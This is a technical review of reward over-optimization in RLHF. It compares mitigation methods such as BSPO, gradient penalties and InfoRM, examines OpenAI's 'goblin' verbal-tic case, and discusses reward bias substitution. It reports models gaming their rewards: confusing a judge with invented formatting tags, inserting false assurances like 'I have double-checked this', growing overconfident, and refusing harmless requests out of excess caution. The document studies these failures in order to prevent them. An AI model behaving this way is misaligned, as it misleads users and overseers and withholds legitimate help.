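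The design follows that of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens predict errors by collecting responses from an ordinary PPO run and pairing each one with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They then checked whether the proxy and gold models ranked each pair the same way. The rankings matched for 75.91% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens and 58.10% when they contained unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Two repeats with different random seeds gave 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more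 common as training went on.

The gap is consistent, but it is between whole responses. A single unsupported token puts a response in the second group, so long responses are more likely to end up there, and the PPO responses grew almost to the maximum length. Many of these responses also come from late in training, when PPO has had more time to find text that the proxy scores too highly. Length or timing could explain some of the gap, even if the reward error is unrelated to the unsupported token. Comparing responses of similar length from the same training step would be a fairer test.

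Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes what PPO's value network learns to predict. Normally, the network learns to predict the reward to come after each piece of text. Under BSPO, its training target after token a is

- the usual estimate of future reward, if a is supported
- a fixed low value, −15 in the experiments, if a is unsupported.

A drop in predicted value to −15 gives the token a strongly negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

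The low value also affects earlier tokens. Suppose the text so far has an ordinary value of 2, but the model picks an unsupported next token 10% of the time. The value becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−15) = 0.3, which lowers the advantage of the token that led there. Once the model stops picking unsupported tokens, the value returns to 2. Dai and colleagues prove that supported tokens then have the same values as in ordinary reinforcement learning. So in theory the method forbids some tokens without changing which of the others is best, whereas a KL penalty affects the choice among all tokens.

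With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score kept rising along with the proxy reward and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods over-optimized, including two that combined four reward models, one by using their lowest score and the other by subtracting a penalty when their scores differed. Dai and colleagues suggest that the four models tend to overrate the same unfamiliar responses, so combining them does not remove the error.

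They also compared BSPO with uniform KL penalties of several strengths. With a KL penalty, the gold score began to fall at fairly small distances from the initial model, while BSPO's gold score was still rising at larger distances. Gao and colleagues had found that strengthening a uniform penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so this is the best evidence here that a token-dependent constraint can do something a uniform penalty cannot. The researchers present the comparison as curves and give few numbers for the size of the advantage.

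They do give figures for another experiment, in which they trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to judge the results. The table shows how often each trained model beat the initial one.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose under all three methods, but only BSPO's responses kept improving as judged by GPT-4o. This experiment had no run with a KL penalty, so it can't confirm BSPO's advantage over that method.

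BSPO worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and improved more slowly with thresholds outside that range. It also kept its lead when the researchers added 15% label noise to the proxy's training data. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model and target only its errors on unfamiliar responses. In the recipe example, the model begins with "I have double-checked this" 2% of the time before training. If the phrase is as common in the preference data, its first token's probability is 200 times the 0.0001 threshold, and BSPO would do nothing to stop the phrase from spreading to 90% of responses. Annotators may have overrated the phrase because they saw it often.

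### Methods that do not select tokens

Several methods reduce over-optimization without deciding which tokens to constrain. One of them, in *Gradient Regularization*, rests on the idea that exploits are often sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model causes a large loss. If J is the expected proxy reward, training maximizes

J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

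*Gradient Regularization* tests this on two main tasks. In the first, models were trained with a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences, and GPT-4.1-Nano then compared their responses with reference responses. In the second, models solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the reward came either from a small language model acting as judge or from a program that checked the answer and its format.

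| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference task, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Preference task, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Preference task, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with a program, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a program, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

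The first three rows show win rates against the reference responses, and the rest show the share of correct answers. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every row, after the researchers tuned the strength of both penalties for each model on the preference task.

In the judge experiment, the 0.5B model's judge score rose sharply when it was trained without a penalty, while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient also grew as the exploitation began, so its size could be used to detect exploitation without knowing the correct answers. Without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%.

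The researchers warn that the method might fail if an exploit is a broad, flat region instead of a sharp peak, but say they know of no reward with this property. Majority voting seems to have it. Once the model answers "1" to everything, all eight solutions earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward gradient disappears. A gradient penalty might slow the model's progress towards that state, but it would not penalize the state itself or help anyone detect it after the collapse.

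*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes both the reward model and the penalty. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector and is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. GPT-4 identified responses as exploiting the reward based on signs such as excessive caution, repetition and failure to address the request. These responses tended to have unusual vectors.

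The researchers therefore replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the distance between a response's vector s and the vectors of responses written before reinforcement learning:

√( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the earlier vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, so a deviation counts more in directions where the earlier responses varied little. The whole response gets one penalty, and a model can change any number of tokens without increasing it as long as the response's vector stays in the usual range.

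Miao and colleagues tested the distance penalty and the KL penalty with the same InfoRM reward model on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the responses trained with the distance penalty in 51% to 62% of comparisons and those trained with the KL penalty in 13% to 17%, with the rest tied. On requests that tested harmlessness, the gap was much smaller, with 30% to 33% for the distance penalty and 24% to 28% for the KL penalty. The KL penalty therefore seems to have held back useful changes more than harmful ones, at least at the strength they used.

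The InfoRM experiments had no gold score, so they tracked quality during training by having GPT-4 compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's. With an ordinary reward model and no penalty, quality fell late in training. A KL penalty prevented the fall but limited the improvement. InfoRM filters the information that the reward model uses, but this did not remove the need for a constraint. InfoRM alone stopped the decline on requests for help but not entirely on the harmlessness test, where two of the four models lost slightly or clearly more comparisons than they won against models trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

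Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the influence of responses whose rewards seem unreliable. A small reward error matters most if it flips the sign of a response's advantage. Their method, sign-certified optimization, asks how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip it. If that layer multiplies a response's internal features f by a set of weights, the smallest such change is

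Δ = |A| / ‖f − f̄‖

where A is the response's advantage and f̄ is the average of f over the group. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, with ε chosen separately for each batch. If A is 0.5 and the distance between f and f̄ is 2, Δ is 0.25, and an ε of 0.1 reduces the advantage to 0.3. If A is only 0.1 at the same distance, the multiplier is −1 and the update reverses direction. The researchers do not stop the multiplier from becoming negative.

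Ono and colleagues used gold models to measure quality on summarization and general requests. Their method, which gives every token in a response the same weight, had a higher win rate in most settings than a GRPO variant, an ensemble of reward models, AdvPO (which lowers uncertain rewards) and BSPO (which singles out tokens). Singling out tokens therefore isn't always the best way to reduce over-optimization, even when the reward comes from a learned model.

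### Comparisons that are still missing

OM-GRPO and BSPO each differ from a uniform KL penalty in more than which tokens they affect. The OM-GRPO mask removes a reward signal, and BSPO forbids unfamiliar tokens instead of penalizing distance from the reference model. To isolate the effect of where a penalty is applied, researchers would have to use the same kind of penalty throughout and vary only its weight from token to token.

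Majority voting makes this easy. In the example where "1" initially has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a KL coefficient of about 0.15 would offset a gain of 1 from the vote, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards. Ye and colleagues used a coefficient one-thirtieth as large. Applied to every token, the larger coefficient would also penalize useful changes to the reasoning. The thirty reasoning changes in the earlier two-route example add 2.47 nats, which would reduce the reward by 0.37, compared with 0.012 at the coefficient Ye and colleagues used.

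The same coefficient should do little harm to a good solution if it is applied only to the final answer. Once the working has reached −5/3, the reference model will almost certainly write −5/3 as the answer, so there is hardly any KL to penalize. Only an answer that contradicts the working would receive a large penalty. This is a strong argument for a heavier penalty on the final answer, but Ye and colleagues didn't test one. A useful experiment would compare this penalty with a tuned uniform penalty, the OM-GRPO mask, and an equally heavy penalty on a random span of the same length.

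BSPO needs a different control. Researchers could give the low value to equally rare tokens chosen at random, or subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any response that contains an unsupported token. If the second control worked as well as BSPO, unsupported tokens would be useful for spotting unreliable responses, but there would be little reason to penalize them individually.

The entropy-based penalties and token-dependent clipping methods have no curves of proxy and gold scores. Researchers could test Archer, TEPO and SENT with the design of Gao and colleagues, comparing each method with a uniform penalty tuned to produce the same total KL. They would also need to examine the text outside the penalized tokens, because blocking one flaw can lead a model to exploit another, a problem called reward bias substitution.

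## A deployed case: creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains that ChatGPT started to mention goblins because of a reward for playful writing. It is a rare public account of a reward flaw that reached a product's users.

### A habit that grew from model to model

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

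The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI gives only relative increases, so it isn't clear how common the words were overall.

At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which placed extra instructions ahead of the conversation. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality asked for playful language that undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other settings combined. Because the instructions invited this kind of language, the gap alone doesn't show that training had rewarded it.

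### Tracing the words to a reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine responses its models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

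Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences in topic, but not other differences. A response that mentions a goblin probably contains other jokes too, and the reward may have favoured those. OpenAI doesn't report rescoring the same responses with only "goblin" replaced, or how large the differences in score were. It concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. The published figures fit that explanation, but would also fit a reward for the two words themselves or for playfulness in general.

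### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI found that mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred to responses written without them.

Shared weights could produce this pattern. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's logit in every context, the word's probability grows by about the same factor everywhere. For example, a word might go from appearing in 3% of Nerdy responses to 9%, and from 0.04% of other responses to 0.12%. The second rate is still small, but it applies to far more conversations.

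OpenAI also describes a second route, through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as training examples. If the reward has made a word more common in those responses, the next round of fine-tuning teaches the model to use it again, without any reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

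This second route matters for KL penalties because a penalty helps preserve the habit if the reference model has already learned it from its fine-tuning data. This is an inference from how KL penalties work, as OpenAI doesn't say whether it used one.

### The remedies and their reported effect

OpenAI took four steps:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026.
- It removed the reward that favoured the creature words.
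- It filtered training data that contained them.
- It added an instruction to Codex, where employees testing GPT-5.5 had noticed the habit at once. Emma Roth's *OpenAI talks about not talking about goblins*, a news story in The Verge, quotes the instruction as "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures.

OpenAI reports an effect only for the first, retiring the Nerdy personality, after which mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring a personality doesn't change the model's weights. Since Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, removing it would cause a drop of about that size even if the model behaved the same under every other setting.

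GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. OpenAI began training it before finding the cause. The increase fits the fine-tuning route, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's training also included the Nerdy reward, so we can't separate the effects of the two routes. It also doesn't report results from a model trained entirely after the fixes.

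### How far preference training explains overused words

OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, but outside researchers studying why language models overuse words such as "delve" usually have to compare a base model with its finished version.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B. Each model continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, producing more than two million words. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although the base model used it only about once. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

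The tuned model had been through instruction tuning and safety training as well as DPO, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version used many of the words and the other didn't. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, to imitate the workforce that often supplies preference labels. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the version with more of the words.

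The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but the reported significance comes from comparing that rate with zero instead of 50%, which would mean no preference. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The evidence for a preference is therefore weaker than the reported significance suggests. When the richer version contained "nuanced", people slightly preferred the other version, choosing the richer one 46.6% of the time.

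A preference this small could still matter if it is real. Under the usual preference formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. At the optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of the richer version over the plainer one by 2.6 when β = 0.1, and by about 120 when β = 0.02. This supports Juzek and Ward's idea that training can turn a barely noticeable preference into a conspicuous habit.

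Later studies separate the stages of training, and they complicate the story. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then gave the same prompts to open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after each stage. These are the results for OLMo 3.1 32B:

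| Stage | Answers matching the 105 models' favourite | "Serendipity" when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

Supervised fine-tuning made by far the largest difference, and the two later stages made "serendipity" rarer. Part of that difference comes from learning to answer at all, because a base model only continues text. The base models already leaned towards the common answers. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers per category, the base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

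One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary prose, but *Not X, but When* (2026) also finds that the standard training stages don't always create a habit. It counts a Mandarin version of the "not X but Y" construction in answers to 1,061 prompts. Human writing had 0.94 uses per 10,000 characters, and commercial models had between 2.38 and 8.68. Twelve open checkpoints, covering base models, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, had between 0 and 1.41, and ten of them were below 0.5. The open recipes mostly lacked whatever made the construction so common in commercial models, though the open models were small and came from only five families, only two of which had a DPO checkpoint.

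Overuse also differs between developers. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete 100,000 English news sentences. "Emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of its continuations, compared with 16 of the human originals. The model overused verbs with similar meanings in 24 of the 34 languages. Its ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini. Juzek suggests shared post-training as one plausible reason for the similarity across languages, alongside English-heavy training data, but the study has no base model to test this.

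So preference training can plausibly cause overuse, but it is not the only cause. Comparing the training stages of one model may not show where the overuse came from. If the model's fine-tuning examples came from an older model that had already been rewarded for using a word, as in OpenAI's loop, the overuse would first appear during supervised fine-tuning even though a reward had created it. A KL penalty during the later preference stage would be too late to prevent it.

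### Would a penalty on the words have worked?

Developers can suppress particular words without much damage to the rest of a model's writing. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compiled lists of words and phrases that models overuse in fiction, such as the name "Elara", and trained models at the positions where one of these was about to begin. The training lowers the score of the phrase's first token relative to several sensible alternatives until an alternative leads by a set margin. It keeps the logits of all other tokens at that position close to the reference model's, but lets those of the first token and its alternatives change more.

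With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, this removed 83% to 92% of the listed patterns from Gemma-3-12b's stories. GPT-5 scored writing quality between 67.3 and 68.9 out of 100, compared with 67.8 before training. DPO on the same examples removed 80% to 82% of the patterns and lowered quality to between 54.6 and 63.0. A constraint that differs from token to token clearly worked better here, though it targeted a known list of words and no flawed reward was making those words more likely again.

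OpenAI's case involved such a reward, and it probably covered more than the two words people noticed. A heavier penalty on "goblin" and "gremlin" might therefore have removed those words without removing the reward that produced them. The model would still have earned reward for playful metaphors, and it could have shifted to the other creatures it already had, such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. That shift would be displacement. Paech and colleagues' software addresses a similar problem by running a second round to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first ban. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, also warn that lists of banned words can change a model's wording without changing its judgements.

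This is an inference, because OpenAI didn't try such a penalty. It also didn't train an otherwise identical model without the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear how much of the increase that reward caused. The whole account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't examine the reward or the training data.

It is also unclear how much true quality suffered. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming, and gives no measure of whether individual responses got worse. Much of the annoyance seems to have come from seeing the same joke repeatedly. A reward that scores one response at a time can't detect that repetition, however accurate each score is.

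A KL penalty depends on how often a word appears across responses, so it could in principle limit the repetition, but at ordinary strengths it would have little effect. With β = 0.05, a bonus of only 0.06 for mentioning a goblin would triple the share of responses that do so, from 3% to 9% at the optimum. A stronger penalty at the points where creature metaphors begin would keep the share lower, but someone would first have to notice that the model was overusing them.

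## Tests of whether exploitation moves elsewhere

A reward model reduces many qualities of a response to one number, so a response can usually earn a high score in several ways. For example, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. If a penalty blocks one way of exploiting the reward, training may strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by penalizing length, which reward models tend to overrate.

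### A length penalty that changed more than length

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. All runs had a uniform KL penalty with β = 0.02.

They then tested the models on ordinary requests, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and open trivia questions (TriviaQA). For each trivia question, the model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right.

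| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers that became wrong after the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With a length penalty of λ = 8, responses got shorter and MMLU accuracy held steady, but the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. The size of the drop in trivia accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to be clearly significant.

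Lamparth and colleagues explain the result by noting that reward models tend to score confident statements above hedged ones. A length penalty also discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. They conclude that the pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that the penalty did harm than that exploitation moved to stated confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 extra points came from lower accuracy. Stating a higher probability doesn't make an answer wrong, so the rise in confidence can't by itself explain the lost accuracy. The confidence figures also come from trivia questions, not from the ordinary requests on which the model was rewarded. The researchers propose checking whether the reward model scored more confident responses higher when length was equal,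 but they did not run this test.

There was also little length exploitation to displace. Without the penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens during training, perhaps partly because training capped them at 256 tokens. With λ = 8, they ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training.

### How removing one feature can raise another

Suppose a reward model overrates both length and confidence, which have a correlation of −0.5 because longer responses hedge more. The reward rises by 0.1 per standard deviation of either feature, measured from the reference model's average, and β = 0.1.

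Lamparth and colleagues derive the optimal policy for features with bell-curve distributions. With two features, the average of each one shifts by

(its own reward + correlation × the other feature's reward) / β

| Reward | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favours length and confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Favours confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The reward for length initially kept confidence lower, because longer responses hedge more, so removing that reward lets confidence rise. The KL for the whole response is 0.5 nats in both cases, so monitoring it would not reveal the change. If length also has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, removing the reward for length lowers average quality by 0.3 standard deviations.

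But confidence would rise by the same 0.5 if the reward model ignored confidence, going from −0.5 back to 0, its level before training. A rise relative to the unpenalized model can therefore mean that a side effect of rewarding length has disappeared, without any new exploitation.

Confidence in the GRPO experiment ended slightly above its starting level, so a return to normal can't be the whole explanation. But the penalty also pushed length below its starting level. In the two-feature example, making responses shorter than the reference model's raises confidence above its starting level even when the reward model ignores confidence, because short responses hedge less. Comparing reward scores for confident and hedged responses of the same length would distinguish this effect of length from exploitation.

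### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other flawed feature changed.

| True quality | Other flawed features unchanged | Another flawed feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
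| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run with λ = 8 as harmful substitution, with trivia accuracy as true quality and confidence as the other flawed feature.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes a feature that carries real information, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. To tell these causes apart, the researchers recommend repeating the training with weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version gives better quality than no correction, the original was too strong.

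A change in either direction counts toward the classes. If a length correction made responses better and also less sycophantic, the result would count as "contaminated success", even though both changes are improvements. So the label "substitution" doesn't always mean that exploitation has increased somewhere else.

### What a fixed test set cannot reveal

Developers often check a reward correction on a fixed set of responses, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit set can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it.

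The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one audit set, but four reference models. The original reward is the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The reference models differ only in how length relates to the other two features in their responses.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Result of the correction |
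|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection |

Discouraging length improves a model's responses if the longer ones are mostly padding, but makes them worse if the longer ones contain more information. The audit set contains no information about which model the developer will train, so every score computed from it is the same in all four cases.

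The proof depends on the audit set coming from a source other than the reference model. If the audited responses come from the reference model and a developer knows β, the developer can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained model will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model often generates responses that the reference model rarely generates.

Audit scores can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well PPO training turned out.

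A second theorem shows that responses from the two trained models are enough to identify the outcome, provided the developer measures true quality and every relevant feature. The proof is short because those measurements define the outcomes. The researchers recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two reference models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A good result would rule out substitution only among the features measured. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out, such as when some responses become much more confident and others much less.

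### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published ways to remove length bias. The first, curve correction, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many responses and subtracts that curve from the scores. The second, which some of the same researchers had developed, finds the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long responses from short ones and removes that direction.

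A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, with and without the corrections. The table gives the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt. It also gives length-adjusted win rates for each reward model's corrected choices against its uncorrected ones.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
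|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve correction appeared to work when the researchers pooled responses to all the prompts, as the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the five reward models went from favouring long responses to favouring short ones.

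The two measures can differ if prompts that need long answers also tend to get higher scores, because the pooled curve includes that difference between prompts as length bias. Subtracting the curve then penalizes length too heavily when the reward model scores competing answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO both compare answers this way, so the pooled measure predicts their results poorly.

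The curve correction significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. Removing the direction raised the win rate for four and lowered it for one. On grade-school math, the curve correction reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% with the RM-RB2 model and changed it by less than a point with the others.

These tests show that a correction can pass the usual check and still make the chosen responses worse. They don't show that exploitation moved elsewhere, because the researchers didn't measure confidence or other features in the chosen responses.

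### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to establish success. Five of the methods showed evidence of lower true quality in at least one setting, though for two of them this evidence came from the test above with five reward models. Twelve papers reported better responses but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's responses.

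The review relies on some judgement. In one of the five cases, the original authors called the drop in quality statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

We also can't tell from the review how often displacement occurs, because most of the papers didn't test for it. None measured confidence in the trained model's responses. One of the twelve did track refusals of harmless requests, and its correction raised them by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

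### Other evidence for and against displacement

Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that applied a similar length penalty in PPO to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training, and the remaining exploit was refusing requests out of excessive caution. The study gives examples of these refusals but doesn't compare their rate with that of an unpenalized model, so they may have occurred without the penalty too.

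By contrast, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *IR³* a case where penalizing one flaw reduced another. Training had made a model over-cautious, and it refused 23.4% of harmless requests. With a length penalty, it refused 16.8%.

Their own method starts with a model that already exploits its reward. They train a network to distinguish the model's responses from those it produced before reinforcement learning, which gives an estimate of what training rewarded. They split this estimate into features and flag those that are unusually active in a small set of known exploits. In one version, they then retrain the model with a penalty on the flagged features.

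In an experiment with a gold reward, this raised the gold score from 3.52 to 4.38 and reduced the gap between the proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41. If the model had switched to exploiting another flaw in the same proxy, the gap should have stayed large. This is good evidence against complete displacement, but Beigi and colleagues did not track features other than those they targeted, so they could have missed a smaller shift. The method also needs examples of the exploit in advance.

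Sycophancy provides another test. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. This suggests that a length penalty could make a model more sycophantic, but the GRPO runs showed no significant increase in sycophancy. The GRPO test used a different measure, counting answers that changed after an objection. The starting model already changed its answers often, which left less room for an increase.

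### From features of a response to tokens

Lamparth and colleagues change the reward for a feature, whereas a token-dependent penalty makes it more costly to depart from the reference model at certain positions. The two are related, since a penalty with varying coefficients β_t can be split into a uniform penalty and an adjustment to the reward:

r − Σ β_t KL_t = ( r − Σ (β_t − β) KL_t ) − β Σ KL_t

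The bracket on the right acts as a corrected reward. Unlike a length penalty, the correction depends on the model's probabilities as well as the text, so the formula for the two-feature example doesn't apply here. Displacement between features is only an analogy for displacement between positions.

At the optimum, whether exploitation moves from one position to another depends on how the exploits combine. Suppose a model can write "I have double-checked this" before its answer and "This answer is verified" after it. The reference model writes each phrase 2% of the time. The reward rises by 0.8 if either or both appear, and β = 0.1. The table compares a uniform penalty with one that is ten times heavier where the first phrase begins.

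| Penalty | First phrase | Second phrase | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Ten times heavier on the first phrase | 3% | 96% | 98% |

The heavier penalty almost eliminates the first phrase, but nearly every response still contains a false assurance. If each phrase instead added 0.8 separately, the same penalty would reduce the first from 98% to 4% and leave the second at 98%. Exploitation would not move to the second phrase, because the model would already be exploiting both flaws.

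GRPO can also speed up the learning of a second exploit, even when the two exploits' rewards add up, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose half the responses in a group contain an exploit worth 0.8 and, independently, half contain another worth 0.2. The second exploit raises a response's advantage by about 0.5. If a penalty keeps the first exploit out of the whole group, rewards vary less and the second exploit raises the advantage by 2. Without the penalty, the same increase would happen later, once every response contained the first exploit.

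The second theorem applies fully to token-dependent penalties, because it requires only responses from two trained models and doesn't depend on how the developer trained them. The first theorem doesn't apply directly, because its proof covers corrections to the reward. But a token-dependent penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, so tests of the reward model alone can't detect any effect of the penalty.

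The list of features would also have to include location. In the example with two phrases, the average number of false assurances per response stays close to one under both penalties. A developer who counted only the total would conclude that the heavier penalty had no effect, when it had moved the exploit to the end of the response.

There is little direct evidence on whether exploitation moves from one position to another. The consistency check for OM-GRPO is too weak to rule this out. Tighter clipping increased the average change at the start of responses, but the reward was accurate, so the shift was in learning rather than exploitation.

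A more direct test would replace the text outside the heavily penalized span with the reference model's wording. Exploitation has moved if this lowers the proxy score more than it does for a model trained with a uniform penalty and the same total KL, and the gold score doesn't fall by a similar amount.
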